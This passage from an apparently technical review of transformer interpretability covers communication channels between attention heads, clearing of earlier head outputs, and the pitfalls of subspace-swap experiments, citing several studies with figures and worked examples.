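Deleting one such part usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. The more convincing experiment replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along its single output direction. A vector pointing one way made the mover head avoid the first name and a vector pointing the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were, so the direction encodes a position in the list.

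A channel this narrow should have a limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one, so that the model must name the missing object. They varied the output of the inhibition heads along three directions. Different regions of this space made the mover head attend to different objects, but the regions broke up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the vector to a region that suits the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, the level the unmodified model reaches with four. The intervention uses the answer, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model, but it does indicate how much a three-dimensional slot can hold and that the model doesn't use the slot fully.

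These channels pass the size test, and the experiments along the inhibition direction come close to a swap. The work doesn't address whether the channels are separate from other variables.

### A census of connections

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed the same score C for every pair of writer and later reader in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. For randomly oriented matrices, C² averages exactly 1/d. In the thirteen-dimensional induction head described earlier, C² between the two heads is 1/3 for the key and 0 for the query and the value, so separate slots produce both unusually high and low scores.

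Between 70% and 89% of the head pairs in the trained models were more than two standard deviations away from chance. The table gives the share of pairs above and below it, by the input of the later head that does the reading:

| Input | GPT-2 small, above / below | Pythia-6.9B, above / below |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Query | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| Value | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

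In untrained models, only 2% to 3% of pairs were this far above or below chance. In two Pythia models, the strong connections appeared within the first thousand training steps, while pairs below chance began to appear only between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and became more common until training ended. So training seems to make many pairs of heads less connected than they would be by chance.

This is the broadest evidence on separation, because it covers whole models that were not trained on synthetic tasks. It is also indirect. Measuring a score's distance from chance in standard deviations shows that a low score is not due to chance, but not that it is as close to zero as in a compiled model. The score also covers a head's entire matrix, so a low-scoring pair can still share one important direction. Finally, the weights show which connections are possible, not which ones the model uses on real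 text.

Wang checked the map by grouping GPT-2 small's heads by their connections. Freezing the outputs of one group of 30 heads, which included all five induction heads, removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random sequences, versus 1.9% for comparable random groups.

Another experiment searched for a subspace shared by all the heads. Deleting two dimensions removed 82% to 96% of the copying ability in six models. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats (units of log probability), so these two dimensions are not a slot for induction alone. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the models with the largest increases had lost nearly all their abilities.

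### Clearing in a trained model

The 2021 hints by Elhage and colleagues that some neurons and heads delete information came mostly from weights. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one head's output through a running model. GELU-4L has four layers of eight heads and a 512-dimensional stream, and it learned from 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. For a head's output o and a later state x of the stream, they computed

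$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{x \cdot o}{|o|^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is still completely present and 0 if it is gone.

For head 2 of the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and then dropped to 0.12 in the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the direction opposite to head 2's output, and together they typically remove 90.7% of it. When Janiak and colleagues reran the model with head 2's output subtracted from what these heads copy, the ratio after the same step was 0.91, so the heads respond to the earlier output and don't just happen to write in the opposite direction. These attention heads perform the clearing step that an MLP layer performs in the hand-built networks.

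The case also shows how clearing can mislead researchers who use direct logit attribution. This common method multiplies a head's output by the final matrix to find which tokens the head promotes, but most of the first head's output never reaches that matrix. The method still suggests that the head contributes to predictions such as "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left the apparent contribution unchanged, so the head wasn't using the prompt to predict "bottom".

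This is the clearest example for the persistence test in a trained model, since the head's output lasts for a while and then other heads remove it. But the unrelated inputs suggest that, along these directions, the head writes nearly the same thing whatever the text is, in which case it may not be storing a variable. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and did not test whether later layers reuse the space.

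### When a swap misleads

Most of this evidence relies on swaps, and Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that swapping a subspace can produce the expected effect for the wrong reason. Two coordinates are enough to show how. Suppose the first holds a variable a, which is −1 or 1, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every normal input, although a later layer does read it. With a = −1, the stream is (−1, 0), and in the other run it is (1, 0). An experimenter who swaps only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gets

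$$x + v\,v^{\top}(x' - x) = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The later layer now reads 1 instead of 0. With the roles of the two runs reversed, it reads −1. The output therefore changes with the variable, and the experimenter concludes that v stores it, although the network never uses a. This mistake is most likely when someone searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the search favors combinations like this one.

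Merullo and colleagues took up the objection for the John and Mary task. Swapping their inhibition directions removed 97.5% of the difference in score between the two names, but switched the answer in only 35% of cases. They compare this with results from Makelov and colleagues, who got −8% and 0% on the same two measures with a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% with a single direction optimised for the effect. The objection is much less likely to apply to Merullo and colleagues' directions, because they came from the weights and not from a search for a large effect.

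Another safeguard is to swap the whole stream as well. In the example, that changes nothing because the second coordinate is 0 in both runs, which exposes the false result. Prakash and colleagues need this check because they trained their mask to produce the output their hypothesis predicts. Their swaps of the whole stream and of the selected directions agreed. Wu and colleagues picked their components by how well they predict the digit or the name, and swaps of the whole stream had already shown that the tokens in question carry the number. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the effect is entirely artificial. It doesn't prove that the network reads exactly the chosen directions, because a whole-stream swap would also succeed if the variable were in neighbouring directions.

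### The same function with a different layout

Correct outputs are even weaker evidence of how a network stores its variables. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) makes this precise for addition modulo p. An implementation that stores a separate answer for every pair of inputs can give the same probabilities on every input as one that applies a single shared rule. But small changes to the first can alter its predictions in p²(p − 1) independent ways (100 for p = 5), while small changes to the second can do so in only p − 1 (4 for p = 5).

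He also used Tracr to compile two programs that mark every position where the previous token is "a" and the current one is "b". One program does this directly and the other in smaller steps. They give the same output at all 98 positions of the 30 possible inputs with up to four tokens, but they keep different intermediate variables in the stream. To see whether interventions could identify the right variables, he removed the two directions that the compiler had used at an intermediate step and recorded how the output changed. He then tested how well changes in the strength of various pairs of directions could explain this response on held-out inputs.

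The compiler's pair of directions explained it almost perfectly. Other pairs taken from the compiled model left at least two thirds of it unexplained, while the best of 500 random pairs left between 1% and 6% unexplained. At the programs' final step, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. When Lžičař let the two directions in a pair mix freely, instead of scaling each separately, the correct pair no longer stood out in three of the four intermediate tasks. Throughout, he relied on knowing the correct pair from the compiler, which researchers studying ordinary trained transformers can't do.
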